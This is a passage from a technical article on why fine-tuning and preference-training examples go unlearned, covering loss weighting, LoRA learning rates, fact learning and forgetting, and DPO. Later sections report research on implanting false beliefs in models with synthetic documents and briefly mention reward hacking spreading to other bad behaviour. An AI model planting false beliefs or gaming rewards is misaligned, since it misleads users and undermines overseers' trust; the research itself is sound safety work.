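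$$-90 \log(1 - p) - 10 \log p$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.1$. There the 90 copies push towards A with a total strength of $90 \times 0.1 = 9$, and the 10 copies push towards B with a strength of $10 \times 0.9 = 9$. The loss on each B copy stays at $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ permanently, and a larger model or more epochs would make no difference. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it never refuses this request. If it samples from its probabilities, it refuses a tenth of the time, and it would still fail to refuse in all five of five independent runs with a probability of 59%.

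A developer who wants the refusal can multiply the loss on the B copies by a weight $w$. The ten copies then count as $10w$, and the best fit becomes

$$p = \frac{10w}{10w + 90}$$

| Weight on B | Probability of B | Loss on each B copy (unweighted) | Loss on each A copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

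B becomes the top answer only when $w$ is above 9. With a weight of 8, a model that always gives its top answer would behave exactly as before, although the loss on B would be much lower. Any improvement on B also makes the model worse on A. If B is a labelling mistake, the weight gives that mistake more influence.

### When the prompts differ

Weights can lose most of their effect when the model can tell the examples apart. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog" on new images early in training, but most of this effect had vanished after 1,000 epochs. For each of 17 weightings, the paper took a majority vote among nine networks with different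 random starts. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image's label. Individual networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. Fine-tuning the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases gave the same pattern.

The explanation comes from linear classifiers. When a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, the model can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters, so no finite parameters minimize the loss. As training continues, the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples on either side. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out the theory for weighted losses. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for whole-number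 weights. Weighting an example by 5 is the same as including five copies of it, and extra copies in the same place don't change which boundary has the largest margin.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct answer's logit over the wrong one. Once $m$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ gives

$$w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

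A weight of 256 has the same effect as requiring an extra lead of $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$, which is large when typical leads are 1 or 2. But leads keep growing during long training, so 5.5 becomes a small part of them. With a loss that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$ for a lead of $m$, a weight multiplies the required lead by a constant, so its effect persists as leads grow. In tests on images, a reweighted loss of this kind beat reweighted cross-entropy (the ordinary loss) by up to 9% in accuracy.

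The effect of the example weights faded only after the networks had fitted their training data, so these experiments don't explain why a model would fail on a training example. They do show that weighting some examples heavily may have little lasting effect on new inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, stops after a few epochs, when the example weights may still matter. Byrd and Lipton also restored part of the effect by penalizing large network parameters, though it then depended on the strength of the penalty.

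### Contested examples under LoRA

Examples on which people disagree fall between identical prompts and clearly different ones. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied these with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, deciding whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The entropy of the 100 labels measures how much people disagreed, from 0 if all agree to 1.10 nats if they split evenly. Steele called examples below 0.4 clean and those at 0.7 or above contested.

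Steele fine-tuned six models, with 66 million to 3 billion parameters, for five epochs on about 1,200 ChaosNLI examples mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones. The training target was the majority label, and the loss on each ChaosNLI example was recorded at 39 points. In all 25 combinations of model, dataset and method, examples with more annotator disagreement tended to have a higher average loss over the run, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.43. Disagreement added almost nothing to what the model's own confidence already predicted, but because it comes from people, it offers an explanation of why an example is hard that doesn't depend on the model.

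The more surprising result was that under LoRA, the loss on contested examples rose during training. The table gives the average change in loss on examples from SNLI:

| Model | Contested, LoRA rank 4 | Contested, LoRA rank 16 | Contested, full fine-tuning | Clean, LoRA rank 4 | Clean, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +0.170 | +0.161 | −0.751 | −0.586 | −1.054 |
| BERT | +0.076 | +0.161 | −0.711 | −0.135 | −1.016 |
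| DistilBERT | +0.058 | +0.119 | −0.547 | −0.335 | −0.983 |
| DeBERTa v3 | +0.019 | +0.050 | −0.047 | −0.048 | −0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.085 | +0.112 | not run | −0.412 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.098 | +0.131 | not run | −0.467 | not run |

The rise occurred even though contested examples had larger gradients. In a rank-4 run with RoBERTa, their median gradient norm was 52.67, about 3.9 times the 13.68 for clean examples. A gap like this is unsurprising once a model has fitted the clean examples. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.8 on a clean example and 0.4 on a contested one, the gradients on that label's logit have magnitudes of 0.2 and 0.6. The combined updates from thousands of other examples can still outweigh one example's larger gradient.

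Steele attributes the rise to LoRA's low rank, which supposedly leaves the adapter too little capacity to fit both groups, so it specializes in the clean one. His tests gave evidence against two other explanations. If training on majority labels caused the rise, training on the full distribution of 100 labels should have reduced it, but the loss on contested examples rose by 0.176, compared with 0.170 for majority labels. If overconfidence were the cause, the problem should have been worse with full fine-tuning, which produced much more confident predictions.

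### Low rank or a low learning rate

Steele used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, to isolate the effect of rank. But LoRA usually needs a higher rate. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines compared the two methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models. Its *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The company's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. Steele may therefore have compared well-trained fully fine-tuned models with undertrained LoRA models.

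Several of Steele's results support this. RoBERTa averaged 56% accuracy on held-out examples with rank-4 LoRA and 68% with full fine-tuning. BERT with a rank-1 adapter scored 33%, no better than guessing. On MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, BERT's loss rose slightly under LoRA even on clean examples. If a model can't fit the easy examples, its training probably hasn't reached the point where easy and hard examples conflict.

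The effect of rank is also evidence against limited adapter capacity as the cause. In eight of nine comparisons across models and datasets, loss on contested examples rose more with a rank-16 adapter than with a rank-4 adapter, though some of the differences were small. If the rank-4 adapter were too small, the larger adapter should have reduced the rise. Steele's scaling of the adapters may explain why it didn't. LoRA normally divides the adapter's output by its rank so that early learning proceeds at the same speed at every rank. Steele raised another scaling factor in proportion to rank, which cancels this division, so the rank-16 models probably changed more in the same number of steps.

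The adapter also has enough capacity to store the labels. Steele trained a rank-4 adapter on two attention matrices in each layer of RoBERTa, which gives it about 147,000 parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for attention layers, it could hold about 300,000 bits. The labels of all 21,000 or so training examples contain at most 34,000 bits. The 2-bit measurement comes from a different kind of model, but the margin is large. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on typical post-training datasets, but low-rank adapters fell behind once they had trained on more data than they could hold. They then learned more slowly, which is different from the reversal that Steele observed.

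The placement of adapters could matter too. Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention layers alone did worse than adapters of about the same size on MLP layers. Steele adapted only the query and value matrices, which are part of attention, in his four smaller models.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested the effect of the learning rate directly by training models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.06 percentage points on their encoder, a type of model that reads the whole prompt at once. When they searched six rates for each method and repeated the comparison with 15 runs each, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, likewise found that LoRA and nine of its variants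 reached peak scores within 1–2% of each other after the learning rate was tuned.

In the search by Alderete and colleagues, the best LoRA learning rate was again ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but it was lower than the one they had started with. They scaled their adapters eight times as strongly as Steele did, so a given rate moved the model further. The product of scaling and learning rate largely determines the size of the first updates, and in their tuned runs it was about 20 times Steele's at the same rank. A harder target also helped. When a decoder, which generates text, had to write a reason after its verdict, LoRA's accuracy rose by 4.0 points and the gap to full fine-tuning closed, although they had expected LoRA to fall further behind. An irrelevant sentence of the same length gave no such gain. The improvement is hard to explain if the adapter already lacked capacity.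 But they measured accuracy on new prompts, so their results don't show what happens to contested training examples at a better learning rate.

The zig-zag path is another possible explanation for Steele's result. Contested examples were only about 1.4% of the training set (not counting any among the 20,000 ordinary ones), and updates on the other examples may have first moved the model's predictions for many contested ones away from their majority labels. Full fine-tuning would then have reached the later phase, in which the contested examples' own updates outweigh the others, while LoRA at a low learning rate would not. This would also explain why changing the targets on the ChaosNLI examples made so little difference, since they were a small part of the data.

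Two observations fit this reading less well. Steele reports that under full fine-tuning the loss fell for every group with no early rise, although he recorded it only every 100 steps and could have missed a short one. He also found that under LoRA the average gradients of clean and contested examples pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so a small plain gradient step that lowers the loss on one group should also lower it on the other. Neither explanation easily accounts for this similarity, but the measurement comes from a single run. Rerunning the LoRA experiments at ten times the learning rate would be the obvious way to decide between the two explanations.

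Gradient clipping adds a further complication. To keep training stable, developers often shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Steele set the clipping threshold to $c = 1$, far below the gradient norms he measured on individual examples. In a batch of one example, clipping would reduce norms of 52.67 and 13.68 to 1, removing the contested example's advantage. But his batches had 32 examples, and clipping shrinks a whole batch by the same factor. A contested example therefore kept its larger share within a batch, but a batch with unusually large gradients could not produce a proportionally large step. Both methods used the same clipping, so clipping alone doesn't explain the difference between them, but it is another reason why a very poor fit need not lead to a large correction.

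### Confident conflicts

A high loss can mean that the model is unsure, or that it is confident in a different answer. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases using the entropy of the model's prediction. If the target token has low probability and the prediction has low entropy, the model has put nearly all its probability on some other token. The paper calls this a confident conflict and illustrates it with a picture of a ball that the training data labels a "truncated icosahedron".

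Tokens with both low probability and low entropy are the best candidates for cases where fine-tuning can't override a pretraining prior, yet ordinary SFT drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero. SFT on 19,000 maths solutions also lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on three general benchmarks from 81.1 to 76.5. Most of this forgetting disappeared when Diao and colleagues left out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy.

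One explanation for the damage is that confident conflicts produce very large gradients. At the logits, gradient size can explain only a small part of it. Take two targets with a probability of 0.001, one facing a single confident rival and the other facing thousands of weak ones. The upward push on the target is 0.999 in both cases. The confident rival is also pushed down by nearly 1, which makes the whole gradient about 1.4 times as long. The cases differ more in how far the logits must move before the target becomes the top answer, which is a long way against one strong rival and perhaps hardly at all against many weak ones. With a strong rival, the model therefore receives strong pushes over more updates, and these may do more damage than any single large gradient.

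The proposed remedy multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model gives one wrong token a probability of 0.99 and the target the remaining 0.01, the weight is about 0.02, and the push on the target's logit falls from 0.99 to about 0.02. In the maths experiment, this method kept the general average at 80.1, and its maths score was 69.3, compared with 69.4 for ordinary SFT. Removing the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, cut the maths score to 65.6, so the model had been learning something useful from them.

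*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) compared several weighting schemes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scheme that gave more weight to tokens the model currently predicted badly left it the most uncertain when solving new problems. The suggested reason is that this scheme amplifies noise in the training data.

Protecting confident predictions could be a mistake in safety training. If a model is confidently about to answer a harmful request with "Sure" and the training data contains a refusal, entropy weighting would remove nearly all of the loss on the refusal's first token, because that token contradicts a confident prediction. Diao and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for overriding a model's beliefs and that it also protects confident errors. They tested it on maths, medicine and tool use, where the aim was to add skills without losing old ones.

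## How many fine-tuning examples go unlearned, and does missing knowledge explain them?

Xue and colleagues made the most direct attempt to count unlearned examples. They fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models, then tested them on the data used for fine-tuning. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples. Xue and colleagues attribute many of these failures to gaps in the base model's pretrained knowledge or to conflicts between that knowledge and the examples. Experiments on single facts, which are easier to control, support only part of this explanation. Models learn unknown facts slowly, but they do learn them if training continues, and they lose some of their other knowledge as they do.

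### What the 15% measures

The figure comes from the multiple-choice test, which counts an example as unlearned if the model misses the original response in all five runs. For the prompt "Explain what deep learning is", one of the wrong options was "is a rule-based system".

However, the models were trained to write a response, while the test required them to choose one from a list. A model could assign the original response a high probability given the original prompt, and so have a low training loss, but still choose the wrong option. Some of the 15.3% may therefore be examples that the model fits well but can't use in another form. Comparing the training loss on these examples with the loss on the rest would show how many.

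Lucky guesses, by contrast, lower the count of unlearned examples, because a model that guesses anew in each run fails all five runs only 24% of the time. To produce 15.3% unlearned examples by guessing alone, it would have to guess on about 64% of the dataset. If it instead picks one option at random and repeats it in every run, it fails 75% of the time, so it would only have to guess on about 20% of the dataset. Xue and colleagues found that the unlearned examples were stable across random seeds, which fits repeated wrong choices better than new guesses in each run.

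### Five proposed causes

To diagnose the failures, Xue and colleagues selected the 1,000 examples that failed most consistently and checked them against five possible causes. They also tried a remedy for each cause, reasoning that a cause was probably real if its remedy helped.

| Proposed cause | Share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the knowledge | 18.7% | Continue pretraining on documents about the missing facts |
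| The base model's knowledge conflicts with the example | 13.2% | Continue pretraining on documents about the disputed facts |
| Examples in the dataset conflict with each other | 14.1% | Delete wrong examples and put the remaining conflicts in separate batches |
| Later training overwrites the example | 17.4% | Shuffle the data and repeat whatever the model starts to forget |
| Training is too short | 14.6% | Add epochs for as long as validation results improve |

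The shares add up to 78%, which leaves more than a fifth of the failures unexplained. The two causes that involve pretraining account for 31.9%. Another 32.0% come from the order and length of training, which a developer can change without changing the base model's knowledge. In one summarization experiment, shuffling and repeating the data raised the score on the first tenth of the training examples from 0.41 to 0.53 (on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference text), while the score on the last tenth hardly changed. The 14.6% attributed to short training is hard to reconcile with the premise that training had converged.

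The checks for the two pretraining causes are crude. The base model counts as having the knowledge only if it answers correctly more than 80% of the time before fine-tuning. A base model with a firm wrong answer also fails this check, so some conflicts may have ended up in the first row. The check for conflicts looks for a large difference between the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning (a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.3). But if a model keeps its original wrong answer throughout training, its predictions barely change, so the check would miss the clearest cases of an old belief surviving fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues used a more sensible criterion, high confidence in a wrong answer, when they chose conflicts to repair.

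Another of their own results weakens the case for missing knowledge. They took 35,000 fine-tuning examples, searched OLMo2's pretraining data for related passages, and had a GPT model judge whether those passages contained the knowledge in each example. The knowledge was absent for 19.3% of the examples and contradicted for 14.5%. Among the unlearned examples, the shares were 18.7% and 13.2%. If missing knowledge were a major reason for failure, it should be more common among the unlearned examples than among fine-tuning examples in general. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different methods. The search also retrieved only 100,000 passages per dataset from a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, so it may have missed some of the knowledge.

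The remedy for conflicts with pretraining had a modest effect. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 68.1% to 70.9% and reduced its rate of conflicts from 12.3% to 8.8%, which left over 70% of the conflicts.

### What continued pretraining adds

The best evidence that missing knowledge explains unlearned examples is that continued pretraining helped much more than longer fine-tuning. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the share of material learned was 65.3% after two epochs of fine-tuning and 66.8% after ten. Xue and colleagues then continued the base model's pretraining on documents about the facts it lacked, fine-tuned it again, and reached 82.1%. The pattern was the same for legal, technical and financial questions. Going from two epochs to ten added 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, while continued pretraining added 15.5 to 18.0.

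To find gaps in the base model's knowledge, they broke the unlearned examples into simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and tested the model on them. For each fact it almost never got right, they collected about 20 documents from sources such as Wikidata and Google Search. They avoided material taken directly from the original examples and mixed the documents with four times as much general text.

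Xue and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone cannot fill such gaps, but continued pretraining changed several things at once. The model that trained for ten epochs saw the same examples in the same words each time. The model with continued pretraining received new information, in many different wordings, and more training overall. Suppose a model has trained on a sentence saying that a drug treats a disease. Twenty articles about the drug would help if the model lacked the background to make sense of the sentence, but they would also help if it had memorized the sentence and couldn't use it to answer a multiple-choice question.

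A better-controlled experiment would compare adding the same 20 documents to the fine-tuning data with adding 20 paraphrases of the original example. If the paraphrases worked as well, the model needed more varied repetition rather than the missing background. A third version, with the same amount of unrelated text, would show how much of the gain comes from extra training.

Xue and colleagues describe the percentages as the coverage of "knowledge blind spots", meaning facts that the base model lacked. If so, two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning had already taught the model about two thirds of the medical facts it was missing. Missing knowledge would then make an example harder to learn, but usually not impossible.

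OLMo2-7B also scored lower on all six general benchmarks after continued pretraining. Its score fell by 3.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 8.1% on a multilingual version. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model was still adjusting to the new material.

### Models learn unknown facts late

Short questions about single facts avoid many of these problems. A fact such as a town's location has one correct answer, and other facts rarely help to predict it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used such questions to fine-tune PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. Before training, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Each time they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

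- highly known, if the most likely answer was right every time (24% of the facts);
- maybe known, if it was right some of the time (23%);
- weakly known, if only random samples were ever right (17%);
- unknown, if no answer was ever right (36%).

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets with different proportions of unknown facts and kept the total size fixed. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but only a small part of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had fitted all of them. The longest MedQA run ended after ten epochs. If Gekhman and colleagues had stopped at about that point, they would also have found most unknown facts unlearned. The two studies used different models and settings, so their epoch counts aren't directly comparable, but a small gain between two epochs and ten doesn't show that the model would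 never have learned the rest.

The training damaged other knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues related accuracy on test questions to the share of the training set that consisted of fitted known facts, $f_{\text{known}}$, and the share that consisted of fitted unknown facts, $f_{\text{unknown}}$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3 f_{\text{known}} - 8.3 f_{\text{unknown}}$$

This simple formula explained 86% of the variation. For a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, it predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half and 36.4% when it has fitted both halves. In the worst case, where a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

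Early stopping therefore protected the model's old knowledge by leaving the new facts unlearned. Removing those facts from the training set barely changed test accuracy at the early stopping point, but prevented most of the later decline. An unlearned fact may be harmless if the developer only wants to teach a format.

### Why new facts go in slowly

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the delay in *How do language models learn facts?* They used invented people so that they knew exactly what the model had seen. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies giving each person's birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. To check that the model had learned the facts and not just memorized the wording, they tested it on sentence patterns it had not seen for that person.

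A model that knows nothing about a person should predict their birthplace from how common each birthplace is overall. If 100 cities are equally common, it should give each a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 nats. But as soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began making overconfident guesses about people it had never seen. Suppose it gives a wrong city 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other 99. The loss on the right city is then 6.9 nats, higher than if it had given every city 1%. When the model later trains on this person, it first has to unlearn the wrong guess.

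The distinction between absent and contradicted knowledge is not sharp, because a model may have no information about a person and still start fine-tuning with a confident wrong answer.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, and the collapse was worse with more new people. The model learned very little about the new people during the collapse, but started to learn about them later in training. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss of knowledge, but not the initial drop.

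The collapse probably happened because new facts interfered with old ones in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which store much of the information linked to each name, rather than because of changes in the attention layers, which look up the name. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a toy network with no attention layers showed the same collapse. The model was small and trained on artificial biographies, but studies of larger pretrained models have found similar interference.

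### The cost depends on which facts overlap

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on known and unknown facts with newer open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held back other highly known facts to see what the model forgot. They tracked these three groups separately and also tried training only some of the model's layers.

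| Layers in training | Unknown facts learned | Known facts in training | Known facts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When all layers were trained, accuracy on the held-back facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the data contained no unknown facts, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the drop.

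The attention-only result also shows how much "unlearned" depends on the training method. With the same examples and base model, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts under attention-only training and 95% under the other method. Tan and colleagues showed with random tokens that attention layers can store arbitrary information, so the 1% figure probably doesn't reflect an absolute limit on capacity. Kaplan and colleagues consider attention-only training useful when a developer wants to teach a task without adding facts.

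They then asked why learning new facts damages the model's knowledge of old ones. If the model were running out of room, or learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, the kind of new fact shouldn't matter much. To test this, they taught the model to match invented places with real countries. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names.

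The model learned all the new facts, even a million of them, whether they used realistic names or random codes. With a million realistic names, accuracy on held-back facts fell by 39 points. With random codes, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every dataset size. At 10,000 facts, the drop was 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of realistic and random names, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the names followed the same order, with random codes the least similar to real cities and fully realistic names the most similar.

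A simple model of memory explains why similarity matters. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a key vector $k$ for the subject to an output vector $u$ for the answer. One training step on a new fact, with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$, changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y \approx \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\, \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

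where $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The angle brackets are dot products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way. Like the formula from Ren and Sutherland, this multiplies an error by a similarity. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys overlap. A random code pushes just as hard towards its country, but its key overlaps little with Milan's. An old fact survives if its correct answer had a large enough lead over the others.

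Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the loss of old knowledge with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and then trained on all the facts with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on held-back facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Neither penalizing changes in the weights nor using LoRA worked nearly as well. So a model can learn new facts without losing much old knowledge, although ordinary fine-tuning usually causes that loss.

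Accuracy fell less on realistic data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on held-back facts by 7.4 points from its peak. Self-distillation limited the drop to 1.7 points and produced an assistant that scored slightly better on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of responses.

### Facts that contradict what the model knows

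Gekhman's unknown category covers both questions the model has no settled answer to and questions it consistently gets wrong. Asked where a place called Benedict is, PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, apparently because it didn't know. A question to which it always gave the same wrong answer would also count as unknown. The second case matters more for the claim that fine-tuning can't override pretraining, because the model already has an answer to override.

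*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases directly by teaching GPT-2 and GPT-J models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more, which either were about invented subjects or contradicted existing facts. With full fine-tuning, the models needed twice as many epochs to learn the contradicting facts as the facts about invented subjects. With LoRA and the same settings for both kinds, they learned the contradicting facts poorly. The LoRA runs weren't extended until the models had learned the facts, so the cause could again be too little training.

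Training on the contradicting facts also destroyed much unrelated knowledge, while the models could often learn new facts without such damage. This seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues, who measured knowledge loss after teaching models facts that were merely unknown. The results differ perhaps because Clemente and colleagues invented answers as well as subjects (a fictional person's mother tongue was "Sylvan"), which may have left less overlap with existing knowledge. They also used older models, with at most 6 billion parameters.

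*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference for information in the prompt. When the prompt added a new premise, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60–75% to about 90%. When the premise contradicted the model's knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% baseline, and fine-tuning barely improved it. This task differs, though, because the model has to set its knowledge aside for one question rather than replace it.

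### Which false facts take hold

The most detailed evidence on overriding knowledge comes from attempts to make models believe false things. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, another language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and the target model trains on them as if they were pretraining text. The main target was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Slocum and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long (20 million tokens in total), plus an equal number of ordinary web pages.

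They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds:

| Kind of fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, though the model often found these plausible beforehand |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but probes could still detect it |
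| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Took hold in some settings, but was brittle |

The researchers tested how deep a belief went by checking whether the model used it in related tasks and kept it when challenged. One model that believed cakes should bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven. In another test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. This lowered belief only slightly for most facts. The beliefs also persisted when Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reasoned for longer.

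Models applied the obvious falsehoods less consistently. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. The usual test of whether a fine-tuning example was learned is to ask the trained question and check the answer. This model would pass that test, even though it still had the old knowledge and used it when asked a different question.

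Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In a strict version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B, the probes identified most implanted facts as false. They missed all the events after the training data ended and three of the five earlier events. A probe might detect an implanted fact even if the model believes it, because the unusual language in synthetic documents may itself affect the activations.

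The plausibility of a false fact to the model before training predicted well whether the model would learn it. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Pretraining therefore affects what later training can teach, but the amount and variety of training also matter. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though obvious falsehoods needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible facts, but for one obvious falsehood, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same number of training steps, reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

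Some failures came from the training setup. A rank-1 LoRA adapter did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapter after one epoch, but produced strong beliefs after ten. Training on synthetic conversations worked about as well as training on documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's turns, but produced weaker beliefs when it covered only the assistant's turns, as is usual in SFT.

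These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning can't change what pretraining taught. Llama changed its answers about concrete, golf and baking, and mostly kept to the new ones when challenged. But this took thousands of documents for each fact, whereas a typical fine-tuning set might mention a fact once. With only one mention, an example can easily go unlearned even though the model could learn its content from more varied data.

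Implanting beliefs can also damage a model's other abilities. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. These models kept their beliefs when challenged better than a model that received the false fact in its prompt, even one specially trained to accept such facts. But they lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

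A new belief also doesn't necessarily lead to the behaviour a developer wants. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks, which is known as reward hacking, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a belief implanted with synthetic documents could prevent this side effect, and found that it didn't. Changing what a model says about the world is therefore not enough to show that its behaviour has changed.

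### The tokens that stay surprising

Missing facts can't explain all the loss that remains after fine-tuning. In the worked maths solutions that Li and colleagues studied, most of this loss was on words that change the direction of the argument. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised the share of tokens with a loss below 0.1 from about 55% to 75%, but the loss on these words stayed well above 0.1. The average loss for a group of them that included "Perhaps" and "Another" fell from 3.54 to 1.53. The average for a similar group in gpt-oss-120b's solutions, which included "Thus" and "Check", fell from 4.08 to 1.78.

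The model had clearly learned something about these words, but its loss on them was still high. A loss of 1.53 is equivalent to choosing among about 4.6 equally likely words, and 1.78 to about 5.9. Even a perfect model would have a similar loss at a point where a solution could reasonably continue with "Perhaps", "Now", "Let" or "Another". The remaining loss may therefore come mostly from having several reasonable wordings or approaches to choose from, though an average can't show how much of it further training could remove. Li and colleagues also selected these words for their high loss, so the words don't represent the solutions as a whole.

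The fine-tuned models still learned the style of reasoning that these words signal. Li and colleagues had another language model label each step of a solution as proposing a new idea, developing the current one, or checking earlier work. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% in gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek-R1 also often moved from one new idea straight to another without developing the first. On new problems, Qwen3-8B did this more often after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions than after training on gpt-oss-120b's.

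So the model learned to switch between ideas without learning to predict when a given solution would switch. This habit was harmful in this case. When Li and colleagues removed the half of DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the most branching words from the training data, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. When they trained it on only that half, the score fell to 56.2%.

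## Why do preference-trained models still misrank many of their training pairs?

Models trained with DPO often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one on pairs from their own training data, even while their loss falls steadily. This happens largely because DPO scores how far a model has moved from its starting point, and a model that starts out ranking a pair badly has to change a lot before it ranks the pair correctly.

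### The DPO loss

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

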